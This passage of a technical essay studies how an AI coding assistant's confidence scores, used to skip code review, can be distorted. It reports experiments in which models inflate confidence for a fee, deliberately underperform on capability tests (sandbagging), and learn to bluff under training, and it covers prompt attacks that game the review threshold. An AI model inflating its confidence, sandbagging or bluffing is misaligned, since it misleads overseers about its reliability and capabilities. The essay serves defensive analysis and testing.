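| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.220 → 0.417 | 0.229 → 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Zhang and colleagues | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.314 → 0.383 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues | 0.102 → 0.155 | 0.264 → 0.309 | 0.257 → 0.274 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tran | 0.230 → 0.411 | 0.497 → 0.375 | 0.220 → 0.203 |

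In Zhang and colleagues' study, all three signals got worse in all three models. Llama became overconfident because it gave up many correct answers without a matching fall in token probability. Tran's results are more mixed. The ECE of Qwen's stated confidence fell, but that confidence still averaged about 30 percentage points below the model's accuracy, as it had before the message.

A new map could correct some of this damage, but not all. In Tran's study, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.852 to 0.630, so it lost much of its ability to rank answers. A probe fitted on first answers also got worse. The probability of "True" kept its AUROC of about 0.86, so it is worth testing, although its calibration deteriorated in Zhang and colleagues' study.

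Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. How well current frontier models resist such attacks is still unclear.

### Token probabilities

When Obadinma and Zhu attacked Llama 3 8B's stated confidence, its token probabilities barely changed. On the yes/no questions, replacing and removing words cut average stated confidence from 43% to 22%, while average token probability stayed between 92% and 93%. The attacks weren't aimed at token probabilities, so this doesn't show that they are safe. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning can distort a model's token probabilities while leaving its answers unchanged.

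Even harmless messages can raise a model's token probabilities. Tran asked Qwen2.5 7B to answer each question again, without suggesting that it was wrong. Its average token probability rose by 0.14 while its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57%, probably because a model assigns higher probability to words it has already produced. A map fitted on first answers would therefore overestimate the accuracy of second answers.

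Instructions about wording can also affect a model's calibration and accuracy. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in models' reasoning that went with high token probabilities, then told seven open models to avoid them. Expected calibration error fell from 0.285 to 0.128 for Phi-4 mini but stayed at 0.191 for GPT-oss. When they told Phi-4 mini to use the phrases, its accuracy fell from 66% to 24.5%. The study wasn't about attacks, but a hostile prompt could contain the same kind of instruction.

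### Why the map lets the distortion through

The map's only input is the raw confidence. It gives the same output for an honest 0.95 as for one that an attacker produced. Let *S*(*x*) be the raw confidence for input *x*, and let *A*(*x*) be the set of inputs the attacker could submit in its place. For a continuous, strictly increasing map *g*,

$$\max_{x'\in A(x)} g(S(x'))\ge 0.8\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\max_{x'\in A(x)} S(x')\ge g^{-1}(0.8)$$

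The attacker therefore only has to get the model to state a different raw confidence. With the earlier Platt map, where *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, a fix needs a raw confidence of about 0.992 to get a corrected 0.8. A model that someone has talked into stating 100% still passes. If the team replaces 100% with 99.9% before applying the map, the corrected confidence is 0.92.

Good calibration on clean data does not protect against hostile prompts, because it only describes averages over ordinary inputs. Suppose the map turns a raw 0.95 into 0.85 and a raw 0.70 into 0.50, and both figures are exactly right on 1,000 ordinary fixes, 600 of which have a raw confidence of 0.95. The contributor then adds 20 mostly broken fixes, all worded so that the assistant reports 0.95.

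| Fixes at raw 0.95 | Number | Worked | Success rate | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 510 | 85% | 0.85 |
| Contributor's | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.85 |
| Together | 620 | 512 | 82.6% | 0.85 |

All 20 fixes pass the 0.8 threshold, but 18 of them are broken. Yet the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 1,020 fixes is only 0.015, which most teams would consider excellent.

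Refitting doesn't solve the problem, because the new map turns 0.95 into 0.826 and the contributor's fixes still pass. If there were about 43 such fixes instead of 20, refitting would push the corrected value below 0.8 and stop the attack, but it would also send all 600 ordinary fixes to a reviewer.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose each new wording has a 5% chance of pushing a particular bad fix over the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* wordings succeeds is

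$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which is 40% for ten wordings and 92% for fifty. A test that tries one wording per fix would report a 5% failure rate. The team should instead take fixes it knows are broken, let a colleague reword each one a fixed number of times, and count how many ever reach 0.8. Even this test can only reveal weaknesses, since a more skilful attacker may find wordings the colleague missed.

### Certified calibration

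A certificate instead proves a limit on the damage an attack can do. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts with classifiers whose confidence provably stays within a known range when an attacker makes a limited change to the input. It combines these ranges into an upper bound on calibration error. It also reports attacks that badly damaged confidence without changing accuracy, even in classifiers trained to resist attacks on their accuracy.

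The Brier score is the easiest way to see how such a bound works. If the confidence of answer *i* must stay between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, and the answers themselves don't change, then

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{attack}}\le\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\bigl\{(l_i-y_i)^2,\,(u_i-y_i)^2\bigr\}$$

In the worst case, an attacker gives right answers the lowest allowed confidence and wrong answers the highest. If a model states 0.8 for everything and is right 80% of the time, its Brier score is 0.16. If an attacker can move each number by up to 0.15, the worst-case score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by always stating 0.5.

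A certificate is useful only if its ranges are narrow. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) calculated certified lower limits on an image classifier's confidence and found very large error bounds. *CalCErt* (2026) works on medical images and certifies each confidence bin separately. It limits how fast confidence can change as the image changes, then combines that limit with the bin's measured error and a margin for sampling error.

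These methods are hard to apply to prompts. A small change to an image can be defined naturally by pixel values, but adding the word "not" to a bug report can reverse its meaning, and a contributor can also add whole paragraphs. None of these three papers certifies a language model's stated confidence.

### Defences that failed

Without a certificate, the team might try to clean or filter its prompts. Obadinma and Zhu tested this approach against text added to the system prompt to lower confidence on every question. Some of the texts were strings of unrelated words, and others were natural-sounding sentences.

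When Llama 3 8B was the target, a filter for improbable text caught at least 86% of the prompts containing unrelated words, but in seven of nine settings it caught fewer than 30% of the prompts written as natural sentences. For GPT-3.5, the researchers used GPT-4 as the filter, which caught at most 24% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged up to 19% of the harmless ones.

Defences that rewrite the prompt can change a model's confidence even when there is no attack. When another model paraphrased clean medical questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell by 13 to 21 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence score. Another defence, which scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and averages the results, changed Llama 3 8B's confidence on more than 70% of clean prompts in every setting. A team that uses either defence has to fit its map with the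 defence switched on, and neither defence reliably removed the effect of the attack.

Asking for confidence in a separate message, which usually improves calibration, didn't help much either. The word-level attacks lowered confidence on 26% of questions for Llama 3 8B and 31% for GPT-3.5. The model still had to read the altered question before rating the answer.

Training on examples of attacks may work better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from a model's hidden activations, using conversations that included persuasive messages. Its ECE stayed below 0.10 after persuasion in all three models. On Llama's trivia answers, however, the Brier score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, so the network probably corrected the level of confidence more than the ranking of answers. The network may also fail against kinds of persuasion missing from its training data.

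In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), fine-tuning the model itself had uneven results. After training on persuasive conversations, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of persuasion attempts, while Llama models resisted fewer than 14%. Asking models for their confidence during a conversation made them easier to persuade. But their confidence usually declined before they changed position, so a steady decline might serve as a warning.

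The safest response for our team is to limit when a high confidence score alone lets a change skip review. Changes from outside contributors should go to a reviewer whatever their score, at least when they touch anything important. For other changes, the team could copy Meta and also require checks that a contributor can't influence through the wording of the change, such as a fixed list of safe categories.

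## Testing the map when the model gains from being relied on

Sending outside contributions to a reviewer stops strangers from exploiting the threshold. But the assistant, or the company that runs it, may also gain when the team skips a review. Suppose the company starts charging for every change the team merges without a reviewer. It now earns money when the assistant reports high confidence, whether or not the fix works, and the team fitted its map before the charge was introduced.

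### The Confidence Game

In the Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues, an agent gains from being relied on because it earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They analyse a two-round version with one task per round, in which a user who does a task herself always succeeds.

In their experiments, a finished task is worth 1 to the user, doing it herself takes effort worth 0.50, and the fee is 0.10. Doing the task herself leaves her with 0.50. Delegating a task that succeeds with probability *p* leaves her with *p* − 0.10 on average, so she should delegate when *p* is above 0.60.

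Each task is either easy for the agent, with a success probability of 0.85, or hard, with a success probability of 0.15. Only the agent learns which, and it then reports one of those two numbers. If the user could see the difficulty, she would delegate all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones.

She doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports the true probability, or strategic and reports whatever earns it more. She also doesn't know whether it is able, with 80% of its tasks easy, or less able, with 20% easy. She starts with a probability for each trait and updates both by Bayes' rule. She observes whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated, so an agent that reports low confidence and gets turned down loses the fee but adds no failure to its record.

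### Why honest reporting breaks down

If all agents reported honestly and the user knew it, a high report would always mean an easy task. Since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, she would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then report 0.85 on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Arghal and colleagues prove this for both rounds, under a mild restriction on how the last round is played.

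In the last round the agent has no future fees to protect, so a strategic agent reports high confidence on everything if that gets it hired. The user may still do well to act on a high report, provided enough agents are honest. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and a share *h* of agents is honest. High reports then come from every easy task and from the hard tasks of strategic agents, so the success rate after a high report is

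$$0.15+0.70\times\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5(1-h)}=0.15+\frac{0.70}{2-h}$$

This exceeds 0.60 only if *h* is above about 0.44. Below that, she should ignore the agent altogether.

In the first round, a strategic agent with a hard task must weigh the current fee against the user's trust later. It puts weight δ on this round's fee and 1 − δ on the next round's. If the user delegates only after high reports, the agent's best response depends on how much loss of trust it can tolerate.

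| If the agent inflates and the user delegates | It inflates on every hard task when |
|---|---|
| The user still trusts it, even after a failure | always |
| The user trusts it after a success but not after a failure | δ is above 0.46 |
| The user stops trusting it whatever the outcome | δ is above 0.50 |

An inflated report on a hard task earns the agent the fee now, but the agent fails the task with probability 0.85 and then loses the next fee. Inflating therefore pays when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), which gives the threshold δ > 0.46. An agent that cares more about the future than this still inflates on some hard tasks. If it never did, failures would look like bad luck again, and inflating would carry no penalty.

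Under-reporting is much harder to sustain. An agent gains from giving an easy task a low report only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. Honest agents always report easy tasks as high, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the report only if they outnumber the honest ones. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting requires the user to think that fewer than half of agents are honest. They also prove that an agent that under-reports must inflate on some hard tasks. Inflation is therefore the main risk for a team that already trusts its assistant.

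### How a language model played

The agent in the experiments was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt included the rules, the true success probability and the user's current beliefs, and described the model as a strategic, high-ability agent whose goal was to maximise its total payoff. For each of 100 combinations of beliefs and δ, the researchers ran the model 20 times on an easy task and 20 times on a hard one. A formula simulated the user, and the model played only the first round.

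The model reported high confidence on 98.3% of the easy tasks and 56.0% of the hard ones, so it inflated less than it should have in theory. Where inflating on every hard task was the only equilibrium, it did so on 71.6% of them. It may have inflated too little because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. Its payoff estimates implied a 68% chance, on average, that she would delegate after a high report, in situations where she was certain to. When one report had the higher estimated payoff, the model chose it 95.2% of the time. A model that predicted the user better might therefore inflate more.

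The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Across the five prompts with a usable figure, the model inflated its report on between 56.0% and 85.9% of hard tasks. The lowest rate came from the prompt that made it write down the expected payoffs of both reports before choosing. A sixth prompt gave the payoffs but not the user's objective. The model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth, so it sometimes under-reported easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues treated this as a misunderstanding and took no rate from that prompt.

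### Real mathematics questions

A deployed model's prompt doesn't include the model's true probability of success, and neither did the test model's prompts for the mathematics questions mentioned earlier. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions. In each pair, the model gave one answer directly and the other inside the game.

| | Asked directly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
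| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share of reports at 0.90 or above | 69% | 73% |
| Accuracy of those reports | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Reports that were exact multiples of 0.1 | 10% | 94% |

The gap doubled, but inflated confidence accounts for less than half of the increase. Confidence rose by about 0.035, while accuracy fell by 0.061. It is unclear why accuracy fell. The drop persisted when the researchers shortened the game prompt, lifted the limit on output length, or removed the instruction to reason.

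Reported confidences of 0.90 or above averaged 0.983 outside the game and 0.978 inside it, so a map fitted on the direct answers would return about 0.87 for both groups. Inside the game, it should have returned 0.74. The questions were the same, so the prompt alone produced this conditional shift. A team with a 0.8 threshold would have accepted most of these in-game answers without review.

Refitting the map would fix the 0.87 but would not restore the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which fell by half. Inside the game, 56% of all reports were exactly 1.0, and any map has to give those answers the same corrected value.

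Inside the game, the model reported a confidence of 0.6 or more on 65% of the questions where it had stated less than 0.6 when asked directly. Part of that rise may be due to chance, because questions selected for unusually low first ratings tend to get higher ones the second time.

### What a new map can repair

A worked example shows how much of such a loss a new map can recover. Suppose our assistant writes 2,000 fixes, half of them easy and half hard, and that 90% of the easy fixes and 20% of the hard ones work. If the assistant reports honestly, high confidence means a 90% success rate and low confidence means 20%. Now suppose it instead reports high confidence on 98.3% of easy fixes and 56% of hard ones, the rates measured in the game.

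| | Easy fixes | Hard fixes | Worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported high | 983 | 560 | 997 | 65% |
| Reported low | 17 | 440 | 103 | 23% |

The old map still turns a high report into 0.9. A refitted map turns a high report into 0.65 and a low report into 0.23, and both figures are exactly right. But a user who delegates only when the mapped confidence is above 0.7 delegates nothing under the refitted map. Under honest reporting, she would have delegated the 1,000 easy fixes, 900 of which worked.

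| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, old map | 0 | 0.125 | 0.85 |
| Inflated reports, old map | 0.20 | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Inflated reports, refitted map | 0 | 0.216 | 0.65 |

Refitting removes all of the calibration error but only about a third of the damage to the Brier score. The rest of the damage is lost resolution, because the model now reports the same confidence for 560 hard fixes as for 983 easy ones.

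The effect of the loss depends on the user's threshold for delegating. A user who delegates when confidence is above 0.6 would still accept every high report, although 35% of those fixes would fail instead of 10%.

Not all inflation destroys information. In Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, an agent with a true success probability *p* reports *r*, pays a penalty for inaccuracy, and gains if the user approves its action. With a Brier penalty of weight β, an approval worth γ and an approval probability *q*(*r*), the agent chooses *r* to maximise

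$$\gamma\,q(r)-\beta\,(r-p)^2$$

Suppose the chance of approval rises in a straight line with the report, *q*(*r*) = *a* + *br*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r=p+\frac{\gamma b}{2\beta}$$

Every report is too high by the same amount, which is 0.045 when γ/β = 0.09 and *b* = 1. Subtracting this amount from each report recovers the true value exactly, except close to 1, because reports cannot exceed 1. An ordinary recalibration map would learn this correction from labelled answers.

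A threshold has a very different effect. If the team approves everything reported at 0.8 or above, the agent raises a lower estimate to 0.8 whenever the penalty (0.8 − *p*)² is less than 0.09. Every fix with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.8 is then reported at exactly 0.8, so no map can assign these fixes different probabilities.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that a user can sometimes work around this by requiring a higher reported probability. With the same payoffs, a user who wants to approve everything with a true probability above 0.4 can require a report of 0.7, because only agents above 0.4 benefit from reporting that much. Her decisions are then correct even though the reports are inaccurate. Our team can't use this method, because it wants a true probability of 0.8 and would have to require a report of 1.1. The reports would also still be misleading for anyone who needed them for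 a different decision.

### What knowing about the inflation is worth

Arghal and colleagues calculate what the measured reporting rates would cost a user in the full game. They compare a naive user, who takes reports at face value, with a sophisticated one, who knows exactly how often strategic agents inflate and has accurate beliefs about how many agents are honest and able. The sophisticated user has everything a perfectly refitted map could provide. If *W* is the user's total payoff, the naive user's loss splits into two parts:

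$$W_{\text{honest}}-W_{\text{naive}}=\underbrace{(W_{\text{honest}}-W_{\text{soph}})}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{(W_{\text{soph}}-W_{\text{naive}})}_{\text{recoverable}}$$

The naive user loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent, and 71% of that loss comes from information that no user can recover. Even a fully informed user would therefore lose nearly half of the potential gain.

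The first part cannot be negative. With honest reports, the user knows which tasks are easy and can make the better choice on each one. No strategy based on less information can do better.

Lost information makes up 59% of the loss when the user thinks 10% of agents are honest, and 95% when she thinks 90% are. A user who trusts most agents is usually right to delegate after a high report, so knowing about the inflation rarely changes what she does.

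Greater ability reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic, the naive user is better off with an agent only if at least 64% of agents are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the potential gain.

These percentages assume that strategic agents inflate on every hard task in the second round. The experiments measured only the first round, and about two thirds of the naive user's loss occurs in the second. The percentages also assume that less able agents report at the same rates as the high-ability agent. When the researchers told the model that it had low ability, its inflation rate on hard tasks was 11 percentage points lower, so the calculation somewhat overstates the loss.

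### When the model gets answers wrong on purpose

Refitting also assumes that the new labels show what the model can do. That assumption fails if the model gains from looking weak, for example because its developer restricts models that do too well on a test of dangerous abilities. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging.

Suppose the model spoils a fraction *t* of the answers it would otherwise get right, at every level of confidence. If η(*s*) is the success rate at confidence *s* when it tries, the fitting data show

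$$\eta_{\text{fit}}(s)=(1-t)\,\eta(s)$$

With *t* = 1/3, answers that would have been right 90% of the time appear to be right 60% of the time, so the map assigns them a confidence of 0.6. Dividing by 1 − *t* would correct this, but the team doesn't know *t* and can't infer it from the record, since a weaker model doing its best could have produced the same one. Our team would waste time on unnecessary reviews, but in a test of dangerous abilities, the same error would make a capable model look safe.

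Current frontier models can perform far worse when asked to. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option reasoning questions at a given percentage of their ability.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
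| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| Lowest score at any request | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Neither model could hit a target score, but both could get almost every question wrong. A model that ignored the content of the questions would still get about a quarter of them right, so a score of 1.2% means that the model was using the correct answers to avoid them. A map fitted on those labels would return a confidence of about 0.01 for a model that is normally right 97% of the time. A score above a quarter doesn't show whether a model underperformed on purpose, so one that did so more carefully would pass this check.

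Smaller models seem to underperform more crudely. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) told three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini mostly ignored the instruction. When the prompt instead told them to pick the least likely answer, both fell well below chance, which shows that they could avoid correct answers.

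Llama 3 8B did comply, by favouring certain letters. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the options and found that the model still chose E about half the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Labels from such a test mostly reflect the correct answer's position, so a map fitted on them would be a poor guide to the model's knowledge.

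That pattern is easy to find by counting letters, but someone with access to the weights can hide it. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a weaker model's answers and could set its score on reasoning questions to within about two percentage points of a target. At the most extreme setting, the model chose the same letter in 97% of its new errors. Subtracting a constant from that letter's score removed most of the imbalance but restored about half of the lost accuracy. When human annotators sorted the errors by type, the fine-tuned model's mix matched the weaker model's.

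Code may be harder to get wrong on purpose than multiple-choice answers. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts about the consequences of an evaluation can make models underperform even when they haven't been trained to deceive. But on programming tasks, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code. The team can run a similar test by giving the assistant the same tasks under two prompts, only one of which mentions that the results will decide how people use the assistant. If accuracy differs between the two, the team should not fit a map on either set of labels until it knows which set resembles normal use.

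### How much the prompts explain

The obvious objection to the Confidence Game experiments is that the model was prompted to inflate its confidence. The prompt included a description of the payoffs and a statement that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. A model that follows instructions well will inflate its confidence under such a prompt, whether or not it would work out for itself in deployment that high confidence is rewarded.

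Much of the evidence on sandbagging has the same limitation. Gan's frontier models and Cacioli's small ones were directly asked to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives the model a motive, but does so explicitly in the system prompt, where the model is told that a high score will lead to modifications that stop it from helping users, so it should covertly underperform. Good instruction-following may make the problem worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models that followed instructions better were more prone to underperform when prompted.

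The objection is strong against claims about a model's own motives, but it matters less for the map, which fails whenever the reporting rule changes, whatever the reason. Operators also write prompts, and Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could encourage inflation through a system prompt users never see. The prompt may not need to mention payoffs. According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), praising confident brevity instead of caution can change how often a model hedges and how often it is confidently wrong, even when tasks are equally difficult. A provider could easily write such an instruction just to make its product sound better.

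Models also inflate their confidence without being offered an incentive, as the small models with saturated confidence do. *Wired for Overconfidence* traces much of this tendency to a small set of internal components that raise stated confidence regardless of correctness, and adjusting only the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration. This looks more like a fixed bias than a response to incentives. If the bias was already present when the team collected the answers used to fit the map, the map accounts for it.

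In some experiments, confidence hardly responds to incentives. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and the penalty for an error ranged up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed.

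This doesn't contradict the Confidence Game, because the incentive was different. Models were penalized for wrong answers and gained nothing by reporting higher confidence. An honest model should state the same confidence at every penalty and change only how often it answers. The stable confidence therefore helps anyone fitting a map, and the models failed only in deciding when to answer. When Wang and colleagues used the stated confidence to decide when each model should abstain, all ten models' scores improved on a very hard set of questions.

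Incentives can also make a model's confidence more useful. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their answers, so they gained coins from a large bet only when they were right. Answers backed by bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those with small bets were much less reliable.

No experiment here shows a deployed model discovering for itself that it gains from inflating its confidence and then doing so. Arghal and colleagues also tested only one model, which is well behind the current frontier, and their test on real tasks used only mathematics questions. The team can still measure the effect on its own assistant by collecting the fitting data under the exact system prompt it will use, then rerunning a few hundred of the same fixes with an added sentence saying that the supplier earns money from every unreviewed merge. If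 accuracy at each confidence level changes but AUROC stays about the same, a new map will probably be enough. If AUROC falls sharply, the team needs to use a different confidence signal or remove the incentive.

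## Rechecking the map after training changes what is rewarded

Adding a sentence about fees to the prompt shows only how the assistant responds to incentives stated in the prompt. Training can leave the effects of an incentive in the model's weights, and the prompt won't reveal them. Suppose the supplier releases a new version of the coding assistant, and the team keeps the same prompt, tasks and threshold of 0.8. The new version may still report confidence differently because its developer rewarded different outputs during training.

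If confident outputs tend to earn higher rewards during reinforcement learning, the model becomes more confident. This doesn't require the model to plan the change or represent the reward internally.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The simplest case is the benchmark grading described earlier, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading is why models keep guessing when they are unsure. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests software patches.

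A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers also use accuracy scores to choose data and algorithms, so the grading can shape a model even when it isn't the training reward. The researchers had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the method.

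More guessing can make a map inaccurate even if the model's confidence in its old answers stays the same. Suppose the old assistant declines 200 of 1,000 bugs and reports 0.9 confidence in its fixes for the other 800, of which 680 work. The map therefore converts 0.9 to 0.85. The new version attempts all 1,000 bugs and reports 0.9 every time. If the same 680 fixes still work but only 50 of the extra 200 do, the success rate at 0.9 falls to 73%, and the map's estimate is 12 points too high.

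### Overconfidence after reinforcement learning

GPT-4 is an early case. OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but lost some of that calibration after reinforcement learning. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), OpenAI's report was the last on a major frontier model to include calibration curves.

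Much recent training uses answers that a program can check, such as mathematics results or code that must pass tests. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ordinary ECE can fall simply because the model gets more answers right, so they also measured a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

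Their explanation starts from the reward itself. For a question *x*, training maximises the total probability of correct responses:

$$J=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Average reward is highest when the model never produces a wrong response. The model can achieve this by putting all the probability on one correct response or by spreading it over several, so Ma, Wen and colleagues go too far when they argue that the optimum puts it all on one. Either way, training pushes the model towards certainty on its training questions. If it is just as certain on new questions that it gets wrong, it is overconfident.

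In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon and elsewhere compared this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option's letter. The table gives results on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

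| Training | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | ECE, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | ECE, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |

The models gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1 even before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning didn't cause their overconfidence. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. For the smaller model, that ECE would be 0.325 before reinforcement learning and 0.263 after, close to the measured values. The improvement in ECE therefore comes mostly from higher accuracy.

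The advantage of supervised fine-tuning may partly come from the answer format. The supervised models gave only a letter, while those trained with reinforcement learning reasoned first, which tends to push the letter's probability close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and in every combination of model and dataset, more than 94% of the responses gave the letter a probability above 0.99. Rewarding correctness therefore had almost no less confident responses to reinforce, and a recalibration map is of little use when confidence hardly varies.

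### An algorithm that pushes probabilities to the extremes

Overconfidence can also come from a detail of the training algorithm. Both of these studies used forms of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that beat the group's average reward more likely. The size of the push on response *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, depends on its advantage:

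$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of biological experiments, such as whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, a proper scoring rule, so accurate probabilities should have earned the most. Yet training with GRPO produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.292. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, ECE was 0.036, and two other algorithms gave 0.038 and 0.040.

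A short calculation shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a true probability *q*, and the model's sampled predictions for it cluster around *m*. One prediction is *m* + *d*, where *d* is small. If the event happens, the reward for this prediction differs from the group's average by about *d*/*m*. If it doesn't, the difference is about −*d*/(1 − *m*). Averaged over both outcomes, the push without the division is

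$$d\left(\frac{q}{m}-\frac{1-q}{1-m}\right)=d\,\frac{q-m}{m(1-m)}$$

This is zero when *m* = *q*, so training stops at the true probability. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the predictions. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about *s*/*m* if the event happens and *s*/(1 − *m*) if it doesn't. Dividing by these cancels *m* and leaves

$$\frac{d}{s}\,\bigl(q-(1-q)\bigr)=\frac{d}{s}\,(2q-1)$$

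For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the push is now always upwards, even when the model already says 0.95.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this pattern in artificial data, where GRPO pushed predictions to the highest available value, 0.99, when the true probability was above a half, and to the lowest, 0.01, when it was below. Events with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore got the same prediction, and a recalibration map can't separate them again. GRPO's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the other methods. Accuracy was 75% with every method, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The calculation applies to predictions of uncertain events under this reward and doesn't by itself explain overconfidence after training on mathematics.

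### When training teaches a model to bluff

Training sometimes rewards a model for making a claim that nobody checks. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when such a reward teaches a model to make false claims.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. It can also answer "correct", which tests can't confirm because a function that passes them may still have other faults. The model gets a reward of *b* for any "correct" answer, since these aren't checked, *r* for "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and nothing for an invalid counterexample. If the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always gets *b*. If the model's counterexamples are valid with probability *p*, an honest attempt to give one gets an average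 reward of *pr*.

The researchers used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. If *k* of *n* responses to a buggy program are bluffs, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

Training should therefore favour honest attempts when *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1.

Most of their runs used logic puzzles, in which a model must say whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. "Derivable" without a valid proof earned *b*. "Underivable" earned *r* if the model also gave a valid list of everything that does follow. On the easier puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a valid list in 77% of its attempts before reinforcement learning. With *p* = 0.77, the threshold is

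$$r>\frac{b}{0.77}\approx1.30\,b$$

If a valid list earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.77 on average, so bluffing should become the better strategy once a bluff earns more than that.

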